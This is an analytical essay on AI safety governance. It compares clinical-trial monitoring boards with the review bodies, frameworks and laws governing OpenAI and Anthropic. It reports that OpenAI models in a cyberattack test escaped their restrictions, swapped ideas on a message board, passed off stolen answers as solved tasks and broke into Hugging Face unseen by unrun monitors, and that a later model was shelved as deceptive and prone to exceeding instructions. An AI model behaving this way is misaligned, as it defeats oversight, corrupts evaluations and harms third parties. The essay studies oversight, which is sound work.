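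The incident also shows that scores don't record how models behave during a test. The cyberattack test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. In a table of scores, those 198 tasks would appear only as failures. But they made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed on the message board, because models that couldn't solve a task honestly kept looking for another way. OpenAI's scoring program also didn't check how a model had found an answer, so a stolen answer could look like a real success.

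The models' written reasoning would have revealed much of this. OpenAI had automated monitors that read this reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after learning what to look for.

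Some executives may have had an earlier warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw messages in which the employees raised the concern, but the employees remain anonymous. If their account is right, the warning reached people who had the power to act but were also responsible for the release schedule. More detailed results would not have resolved that conflict, so the warning also needed to reach someone who wasn't responsible for the release.

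### What the Safety and Security Committee was told

The first public record of the SSC's involvement dates from after the break-in. On July 24, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI writes in its technical report that the investigation and repairs went through its established safety governance, and describes the roles of the SAG and the SSC, but gives no date for when either group first heard of the problem.

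Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether the SSC knew in May, June or early July that models were getting around their restrictions. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed and what the committee did. Management may have told the SSC promptly. But if the committee had not heard of the message board, its power to demand reports would not have helped, because it would not have known what to ask about.

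The independent statistical group sends a DMC the results on a schedule, whether or not anyone at the sponsor thinks they contain a problem, so the DMC doesn't have to know what to ask. An equivalent for the SSC would be a regular list of every case in which a model broke out of its restrictions, including those staff considered minor. The list would have included both the late-May observation and the June 27 alert.

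Such a list might still have arrived too late. Only two weeks passed between the June 27 alert and the break-in, and a DMC that met every few months would probably have missed the whole episode. In trials, the sponsor's own safety staff investigate individual adverse events as they occur, so urgent cases don't have to wait for the DMC, which looks for patterns across events.

OpenAI has since tried to speed up its staff's response. Its monitors now alert researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. Under rules like these, the on-call staff on June 27 might well have had to stop the test. OpenAI's outline of the new rules doesn't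 mention notifying the SSC, so the rules may speed up the response without keeping the committee better informed.

### Whether executives could wait for the judgment

A developer could copy the other half of the trial arrangement by keeping test results from the executives responsible for products and sales until the reviewers had written down their judgment. The SAG, for example, would decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold before anyone planning its launch saw the results.

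The delay need not be long. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its first judgment on Astra's cyber capability after a few days of tests and expert opinion, and announced it the next day. A product executive at OpenAI would have had to wait less than a week for this judgment, while a trial sponsor may have to remain blinded for years.

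The reason for making executives wait for the results would differ from the one in trials. Knowing a trial's early results can bias the later ones, but a finished test of a model keeps the same score whoever sees it. An executive could still influence how the score is interpreted and what happens next. One who knew that a model was one answer over the warning level could press for a new test, a different expert or a more generous reading of the borderline cases. Reviewers who had already recorded their judgment would be harder to sway, and they would have to explain any change of mind.

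A developer would find it hard to keep test results secret from its own staff. A trial sponsor's executives can't work out who received the drug by looking at patients, but many of a developer's employees can use a new model before its release, and some could run a rough version of the same test in an afternoon. Keeping the results from the chief executive would be even harder, because whoever decides on a release must eventually see them. A rule could delay this, but it couldn't withhold the results from the chief executive the way a trial withholds them from a sponsor.

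A broad rule limiting who can see results could also be dangerous. After the Astra results and the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Someone with authority over expensive projects had to know about the danger to do that. The June 27 alert failed to reach the right leaders even though everyone involved was free to pass it on. Employees might have told even fewer people if they had also had to wonder whether they were allowed to mention it.

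The rule could be safe if it withheld only scores from planned tests, and only from the people who sell or launch the model. Security staff, and anyone with the power to stop a training run, would see the scores at once. Any sign of immediate danger would go to everyone who could act on it. Trials do something similar. An urgent adverse event goes straight to the sponsor's safety staff, while the comparison between groups stays with the DMC.

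A developer unwilling to go that far could send the testers' full report to the SSC and management at the same time. Executives could still press the SAG to interpret the results favorably, but the SSC could compare the original report with the version management later presented.

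## Whether a recommendation binds the company

Reviewers who have seen the evidence and judged it honestly can still lose the argument, because someone else usually makes the decision. A company's rules can give their opinion four degrees of force:

- Advice: the decision-maker can accept it, reject it or ignore it.
- Advice that needs a written answer: the decision-maker can still reject it, but must record the reasons.
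- Veto: the decision-maker can go ahead unless the reviewers object.
- Required approval: the decision-maker can't go ahead until the reviewers agree.

Required approval and a veto differ when the reviewers do nothing. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, and a committee of part-time directors has not finished reading the test reports. If the release requires the committee's approval, the company has to wait. If the committee has only a veto, the company can release the model on Friday unless the committee uses it. The committee also cannot veto a release it doesn't know about.

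Requiring the company to answer a recommendation in writing would not stop a release, but it would make a careless rejection less likely, because the executive who must sign an explanation of why the reviewers are wrong knows that a court may one day read it.

### What happens when a sponsor refuses

In almost every trial, a data monitoring committee (DMC) can only advise the sponsor. Its charter can require the sponsor to reply in writing, but the sponsor can still reject the advice. Doing so is harder than it sounds, though, because a trial depends on many people the sponsor doesn't control.

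Suppose the DMC in the hypothetical diabetes trial recommends stopping because of the 28 heart attacks on the drug against 12 on placebo, and the sponsor wants to continue. Several things could then make the sponsor reconsider:

- **Its own legal duty.** Under Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 312.56, a sponsor that determines that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the trial, at the latest five working days after deciding that it should end. A sponsor that carries on has to maintain that the risk is acceptable after experts it chose have advised the opposite.
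- **Ethics committees.** An institutional review board can suspend or withdraw its approval of research that is causing unexpected serious harm. That would close the trial at the hospitals the board oversees.
- **Investigators.** The doctors who run the trial are responsible for their own patients' safety, and can stop enrolling them. Participants may also have to be given important new findings that could change their minds about taking part.
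- **FDA.** The agency can order a halt, called a clinical hold. It can also read the committee's minutes after the trial, when the sponsor wants approval to sell the drug.
- **Courts.** If a patient has a heart attack after the refusal, the patient's lawyers will want to show a jury the committee's written advice. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits over Vioxx, although those suits concerned far more than the advice of one monitoring board.
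- **The members themselves.** They can resign, which the sponsor would have to explain to FDA under the 2024 draft guidance.

Most of these people can act only if they learn what the DMC advised, but the committee works in confidence. A sponsor could reject the advice and say little about it for some time. This would still be a large risk, because the sponsor needs FDA approval at the end.

A developer doesn't depend on outsiders in this way, because it can finish its model without hospitals or patients. The force of a recommendation therefore depends much more on the company's own rules. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objected that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

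### Sponsors that complied and sponsors that did not

Sponsors can act quickly on a warning of harm. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 people. On December 2 the trial's monitoring board told the company that 82 people taking torcetrapib with an older drug had died, compared with 51 taking the older drug alone. If torcetrapib had no effect on deaths, chance would produce at least that many more deaths in the torcetrapib group in about one trial in 200. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day and abandoned the drug, after spending roughly $800 million on it.

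Argos Therapeutics, a small American company, did the opposite. It was testing a personalised immune treatment for advanced kidney cancer in 462 patients. In February 2017 the DMC recommended stopping the trial for futility, meaning the trial was unlikely to show a benefit even if completed. Argos discussed the results with the FDA and continued the trial. Median survival was 27.7 months for patients who received the treatment with a standard drug and 32.4 months for those who received the standard drug alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Argos ended the trial in 2018 after another analysis and filed for bankruptcy later that year.

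A milder case followed in 2020, in a liver cancer trial run by Celsion, another small company. The hazard ratio was 0.903, and the trial's limit for futility was 0.900. The DMC advised Celsion to consider stopping but left the choice to the company. Celsion kept following the patients for some months before it stopped.

Both companies were resisting advice about futility. When a treatment merely fails to work, the sponsor faces few of the pressures listed above, because it isn't obviously exposing anyone to a new danger. Each company also had a lot to lose, having staked much of its future on one product. Merck's response to the VIGOR board was closer to a dispute about safety, but that board asked for an early analysis of heart problems and didn't advise stopping the trial.

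Three cases are too few to show how often sponsors refuse a DMC's advice. The pattern may be that sponsors follow advice when refusing would expose them to regulators and courts, and feel freer to resist otherwise. If so, an AI developer that copied the DMC's advisory role without those outside pressures would give its reviewers much less influence than a DMC has.

### OpenAI's management and the Safety Advisory Group

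OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only advise. The chief executive or a designee decides, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by prolonging the debate.

A good argument for this clause is that one slow or absent reviewer might otherwise delay an urgent repair or the withdrawal of a dangerous model. But the clause isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make a model safer, so it also allows management to release a model before the SAG has finished its work.

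The SAG must give management a rationale for its recommendations, but Appendix B does not require management to answer in writing or explain why it rejected a recommendation. The company commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but it could leave out that the SAG had advised against the release.

On paper, the framework also limits management by requiring a model that reaches the "High" threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. If the SAG finds that the safeguards don't meet this standard and the chief executive disagrees, the rule seems to forbid the release, but the chief executive has the final say on whether the company has met it.

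OpenAI can also relax the safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

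The framework doesn't require the SAG or the board to approve this change, so the ordinary rule applies and management decides.

The board can reverse a management decision or order a different course. This power is useful while a model runs only on OpenAI's own computers, because the company can still withdraw the model, but it would be of little use after OpenAI had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because other people would already have copies.

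### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board has much stronger powers than the SAG. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can also require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

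The second power matters because capability thresholds cover only some dangers. OpenAI's framework tracks three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model stayed below every threshold but had deceived its testers in a way that alarmed the SSC, the committee could still stop the release. A DMC can also recommend stopping a trial when the results have not crossed a statistical limit, but it cannot order the trial to stop.

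The agreement mentions halting "the release of models or AI systems" but not halting training. The SSC might still have authority over training, since it oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and pausing a training run could count as a measure to reduce risk. This matters because a dangerous model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

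The contract would settle some of this, but OpenAI hasn't published it. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI also hadn't explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the SSC has to approve every major release beforehand or may only intervene when it objects. The phrase "approval right" suggests that it has to approve them, but the word "effective" leaves some doubt. The agreement defines the right as following the practice before the reorganisation.

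If OpenAI ignored the committee, the attorney general could take a dispute under the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI must give him the contract and any important amendment, and notify him before it materially changes the SSC's authority. The nonprofit's board can also remove the company's directors, though all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Both sanctions are real, but they would be slow to take effect if a release were only days away.

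### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has formal power to approve or stop the development or deployment of a model. On paper, this is a stronger position than that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because the RSO's approval is part of the decision itself. But the RSO is an executive, so that approval comes from within management.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have to approve a Risk Report in advance only if it relies heavily on the danger that other developers already pose. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, but a rival already sold an equally helpful model. Executives would need both bodies' approval before they could justify a release mainly on that basis.

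Requiring approval is sensible here. The argument is tempting because a company can use it whenever a competitor is careless. If every developer accepted it, they could all become less safe together. OpenAI puts more conditions on its version of the argument but doesn't require anyone outside management to agree. A company could combine those conditions with a required approval.

In other cases the board and the trust can act only afterwards, through their ordinary powers. The board can overrule the chief executive, and the trust can replace the directors it elects.

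Anthropic had committed to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. That may be true, but it means executives now decide how to respond to a finding of danger that would previously have required a pause.

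| Decision | Who makes it | Whose approval it needs first | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a trial after a DMC advises stopping | Sponsor | Nobody's | FDA; ethics committees at their own hospitals |
| Releasing a model at OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | Possibly the SSC's, under an unpublished contract | SSC; nonprofit's board |
| Relaxing OpenAI's safeguards because a rival has weaker ones | Chief executive or a designee | The same as for a release | SSC; nonprofit's board |
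| Developing or deploying a model at Anthropic | RSO, and the chief executive for Risk Reports | Nobody's outside management, normally | Board, through its general powers |
| Relying heavily on the danger from Anthropic's rivals | Chief executive and RSO | The board's and the LTBT's | Board |

### GPT-4 in India

An approval rule can fail because nobody asks for approval. Before the current arrangements existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve their most capable models before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine on a small number of users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then unreleased, without the joint board's approval.

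Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4. It later confirmed that some of the results came from an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the independent directors on OpenAI's own board learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

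In this case the reviewers had the strongest of the four powers, but it made no difference because the people running the test went ahead without them. A developer could guard against this with a technical control, such as a system that blocks outside users from a new model until someone from the review body enters a code. Clinical trials have a rough equivalent, since a pharmacist will not normally hand out a trial drug at a hospital whose ethics committee has not approved the trial.

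### Two requests for delay

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, Zico Kolter testified about the SSC's two formal requests for delay. His testimony is the best evidence that a review body can delay a model at OpenAI.

Kolter said the SSC "requested" the delays. The company may have agreed because it knew the SSC could compel it, or because it thought the delays were reasonable anyway. Either is a good result for safety, but only a disagreement would show how much the formal power adds. The length of the delays would matter too, since a three-month delay that let a competitor release first would be much stronger evidence of the SSC's influence than a three-day delay to finish a test.

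The SSC caused the other delays by asking for more data. These delays suggest that OpenAI waits for the committee to finish, at least for some models, as it would if the committee's approval were required. They are the strongest public sign that the "effective approval right" is more than a veto.

### The slowdown of Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra tests a different kind of binding force, a rule written in advance that is supposed to bind the company whoever is in charge. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the "Critical" threshold until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework itself doesn't specify any. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before a model reached that threshold.

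OpenAI then took these steps in 2026:

- **August 7:** It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused work on the model that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules.
- **August 18:** In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that, besides the two-week pause in training, many tasks involving Astra had stopped and its largest planned training run was on hold.
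- **August 28:** It restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements.
- **September 1:** It determined that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and also that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **September 3:** It released the model.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result, and it estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work required. The framework evidently constrained OpenAI to some extent, since the company linked the pauses to it and made the results public.

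But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Whether that broke the rule depends on when it had "specified" the necessary safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it did so on August 7, when it listed its new controls, and that work meeting them could continue. Not For Private Gain replied that OpenAI was improvising measures the framework was already supposed to contain. The criticism is fair, because a company that writes the standard after seeing the model can choose one it can meet. That doesn't mean the safeguards were weak. In OpenAI's tests, for instance, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

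It isn't known which body ordered the slowdown. In its announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI wrote that "we" had reached each conclusion, without saying whether the SAG, the SSC or the chief executive had decided. The US government doesn't appear to have ordered it, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. The SAG may have recommended every step and the SSC may have approved it, or management may have acted first and told both bodies afterwards.

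OpenAI also added a stronger kind of control to its development process. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Staff therefore can't use a new model of this kind until it has been tested for whether it behaves as intended. This works like a required approval, because the model stays unused if nobody acts. The strength of the control depends on who judges the results and whether an executive can waive them. The overview explains neither.

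### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The next case came within weeks, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. As Jackson summarised the explanation, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

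The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the decision within a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. So OpenAI may have had reasons beyond the tests, including concern for its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in. But abandoning a release is expensive, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it.

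Jain gave the reasons, but under the Preparedness Framework the head of safety doesn't make the final decision on a release. Public accounts attribute the decision to the company, and it is unclear whether the SAG recommended it, the SSC required it or management made it alone. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without the government.

The Astra decisions show that OpenAI will hold back a model at considerable expense when its management is worried, but not what happens when only the reviewers are worried, which is the situation decision rights exist for. Clinical trials provide at least a few public examples of that kind of disagreement, such as the one at Argos, but there is no equally clear public example from an AI developer. This may be because developers' managers usually agree with their reviewers, or because disagreements stay inside the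 company.

On the day of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI proposed a rule that would apply earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused in August. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A required document only binds a company if someone has the authority to read and reject it, because staff could otherwise satisfy the rule by writing a poor one.

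### When the law makes a framework binding

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and in 2024 a developer that broke its own would mainly have risked embarrassment. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act imposes reporting duties and requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

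SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company. It doesn't set capability thresholds or require a committee with a veto. If a framework promises a safety review but gives the chief executive the final decision, the company would be penalized for skipping the review, but not if the chief executive overruled the reviewers.

This gives developers a reason to promise less in the document that counts. Under the California law, that document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and not the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found these commitments in the older document but missing or weaker in the newer one:

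- stopping further development when a model reaches a Critical threshold
- working with outside parties on evaluations and on tests of safeguards, which the newer document only says OpenAI "may" do
- making the SAG responsible for judging threat models, capability thresholds and safeguards
- covering models that OpenAI uses only internally

If this comparison is right, the state probably couldn't fine OpenAI under this provision for ignoring the SAG, or for failing to halt development of a model like Astra. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That might apply if OpenAI claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework when it didn't, although the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

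Signing the European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they meet those duties by following the code. As in California, the company writes much of the standard it must meet. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, carrying it out, and going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance.

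In August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, gained the power to fine companies for breaches. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a model's risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. That last power is the nearest thing developers face to an FDA clinical hold, although a model, unlike a drug, can go on sale without the regulator's approval.

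### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex that month without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. GPT-5.3-Codex is a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the allegation and said it was confident that it had complied, *Fortune* reported on February 10.

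The disagreement is about one row in a table. OpenAI's requirements for a model with High cyber capability include safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project read this requirement as applying to every model at that level.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

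The requirement contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project's reading. But the neighbouring column, which describes the danger that the safeguards address, refers to models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the requirement was meant only for that danger. The Midas Project's reading is more literal. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the row before the release.

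OpenAI interpreted its own rule when it already had a model it wanted to release, whereas a sponsor and a DMC settle their charter before any results arrive. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain still described the alleged violation only as something "some have claimed".

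## When reviews happen and who sets the date

Even a binding rule gives less protection if the company can choose when to apply it. A sponsor that checked its trial results every week could stop the trial when the drug happened to look best. Similarly, an AI developer that didn't like a test result could run the test again a few days later. To address this problem, people who run trials set the dates of their interim analyses before they have any results.

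### Why trials fix the dates in advance

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. When each arm had 143 participants, 45 had done well in one arm and 29 in the other. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if the treatment has no effect) was 0.042, below the usual limit of 0.05, so a sponsor could have stopped the trial there and announced a success. With one participant fewer in each arm, the result was not significant. At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 participants, but the p-value was 0.212.

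Some trials schedule interim analyses by the calendar. HAMLETT, a trial of whether people should stay on antipsychotic drugs after a first psychosis, planned them for one year and three years after the start, according to its protocol, *To continue or not to continue?* Other trials schedule them by the amount of data collected. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after a stroke planned interim analyses for when 25%, 50% and 75% of its 690 participants had completed 90 days of follow-up. The LIGHT trial of Contrave timed its analyses by the number of cardiovascular events.

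Scheduling a review after a set number of events has two advantages over scheduling it by date. At a yearly meeting, there might be sixty heart attacks to review or only ten, which are too few to learn much from. The sponsor also can't pick a convenient date for the review, because it doesn't control when the events happen.

### Five looks at the 5 percent level

Even with fixed dates, each additional look at the data raises the chance of a false positive. If a sponsor ran five separate trials of a useless drug and tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

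Five looks at one trial raise the chance of a false positive less than five independent tests would, because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. A trial that crosses the limit by chance at the second look has often already crossed it at the first. With equally spaced looks, the chance of a false positive is 5.0% at the first look, and the next four add 3.3, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.6 percentage points. The total is about 14%, nearly three times the rate the sponsor meant to allow.

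*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, a study of experiments that compare two versions of something, reports similar figures from simulations. Looking at the results repeatedly without adjusting for it raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

Statisticians have worked on this since the 1940s. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* traces the methods back to Abraham Wald. Factories used his test for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in trials, possibly because it could continue forever without reaching a decision. Peter Armitage and Stuart Pocock later developed stricter limits for trials with a planned end.

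### The O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

The O'Brien-Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the first look and weaker evidence as data accumulate. It measures evidence with a z-score, the size of a difference relative to the variation expected from chance. For two arms of equal size, z is roughly the difference in the number of events divided by the square root of the total number of events.

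With five equally spaced looks, the limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k), where the constant 2.04 keeps the false-positive rate across all five looks at 5%.

Suppose the hypothetical diabetes drug is meant to prevent heart attacks. The trial will end after 200 heart attacks, and the committee will review the data after every 40. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in the drug's favour that would cross the limit.

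| Look | Heart attacks so far | Limit (z) | Equivalent p-value | Heart attacks on placebo and on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 35 and 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 55 and 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 75 and 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 95 and 65 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 115 and 85 |

The required gap is 30 heart attacks at every analysis, which is a very large difference among 40 events and a modest one among 200. The early analyses raise the final threshold only slightly, to 115 against 85, compared with 114 against 86 in a trial with a single analysis at the end.

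Other methods distribute the risk differently. For five looks, Ciolino and colleagues give Pocock's limit as a p-value of about 0.016 at every look, and Peto's as 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last. A split of 28 against 12 at the first look would cross Pocock's limit but fall far short of O'Brien and Fleming's.

The choice of stopping limits can decide when a trial ends. The Brazilian stroke trial used fairly loose early limits and stopped at its first interim analysis, after 174 participants had completed follow-up. The p-value was 0.004, which was below the trial's limit of 0.0125 but not low enough to stop under O'Brien-Fleming limits. The estimated benefit barely changed in the final analysis of 221 patients, but this is only somewhat reassuring because just 47 of them were new.

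### When the dates slip

A committee can't always meet on the day of the fortieth heart attack. In the 1980s Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this with a spending function, which treats the false-positive rate as a budget and sets how much of it the trial may have used by any point. The version that imitates the O'Brien-Fleming limits, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes, is:

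α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(c/√t)]

The symbols mean the following:

- **t** is the fraction of the planned data collected so far, so 50 of 200 heart attacks gives 0.25.
- **α(t)** is the false-positive risk the trial may have spent by that point.
- **α** is the whole budget, which is 0.025 for the risk of wrongly finding that the drug is better.
- **Φ(x)** is the probability that a standard normal variable (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x.
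- **c** is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. For a budget of 0.025, c is 2.24.

At the end of the trial, t is 1 and the formula gives exactly α. The trial may have spent only about 0.15 of its 2.5 percentage points by the halfway point, and about 1 percentage point by the three-quarter point. If the committee meets after 53% of the events instead of 50%, the statisticians put 0.53 into the formula and recalculate the limit.

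This flexibility is allowed only if the timing does not depend on the results. A committee can move a meeting because a member is ill, but calling an extra review because the drug seems to be doing well invalidates the calculation.

DMCs treat harm differently and can hold an unscheduled meeting when, for example, deaths cluster in one arm or another trial of the same drug reports a danger. An extra safety review doesn't give the sponsor another chance to declare success, as long as nobody uses it to stop the trial for benefit. It does increase the chance of a false alarm, which committees accept.

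Trials can also set a lower threshold for harm than for benefit at the scheduled looks. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, the protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other COVID-19 treatments, sets z-score thresholds for benefit of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trial. The thresholds for harm are 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36. At the first look, a z-score of 2.5 would have crossed the threshold if the drug was doing worse than placebo, but not if it was doing better.

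### Reviews that wait for a release

AI developers' safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The evaluations before deployment are tied to a planned release, and the company chooses the release date. If that date is already firm, testers have only the time left before it.

A launch date seems to have limited the time for safety testing at OpenAI. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week that May to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

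In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. A short test can still be a good one. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, and OpenAI needed only a few days in 2026 to reach its first, alarming judgment of Astra. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a one-week review would have missed them.

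Tying reviews to releases also causes problems when releases stop. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Although cautious, the pause removes the event that would normally prompt a review. If the company keeps using new models internally, it needs another trigger for reviewing them.

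### Anthropic's intervals

The first version of Anthropic's policy set a testing schedule that didn't depend on releases. Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework required tests at every doubling, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. These compute thresholds resembled the practice in clinical trials of scheduling reviews after a set number of events, such as heart attacks.

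*A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* preferred OpenAI's interval between tests, which was shorter than Anthropic's. It noted that one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and that another might emerge over only a threefold increase. A threefold increase could fall entirely between two of Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI would test at least once during it.

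In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the testers had used the extra days to get better at drawing out what the model could do. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

A three-day delay in a three-month interval is trivial, and the explanation is believable. But the delay was identifiable only because Anthropic had a deadline. A company that reviews a model "before release" can't be late, and outsiders can't tell whether it rushed the review. The episode also shows that a fixed interval can lead to rushed work, just as a launch date can.

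Anthropic's current policy schedules reports instead of tests. Each Risk Report describes the company's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report follows within six months. A model that staff started using the day after a coverage date might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months.

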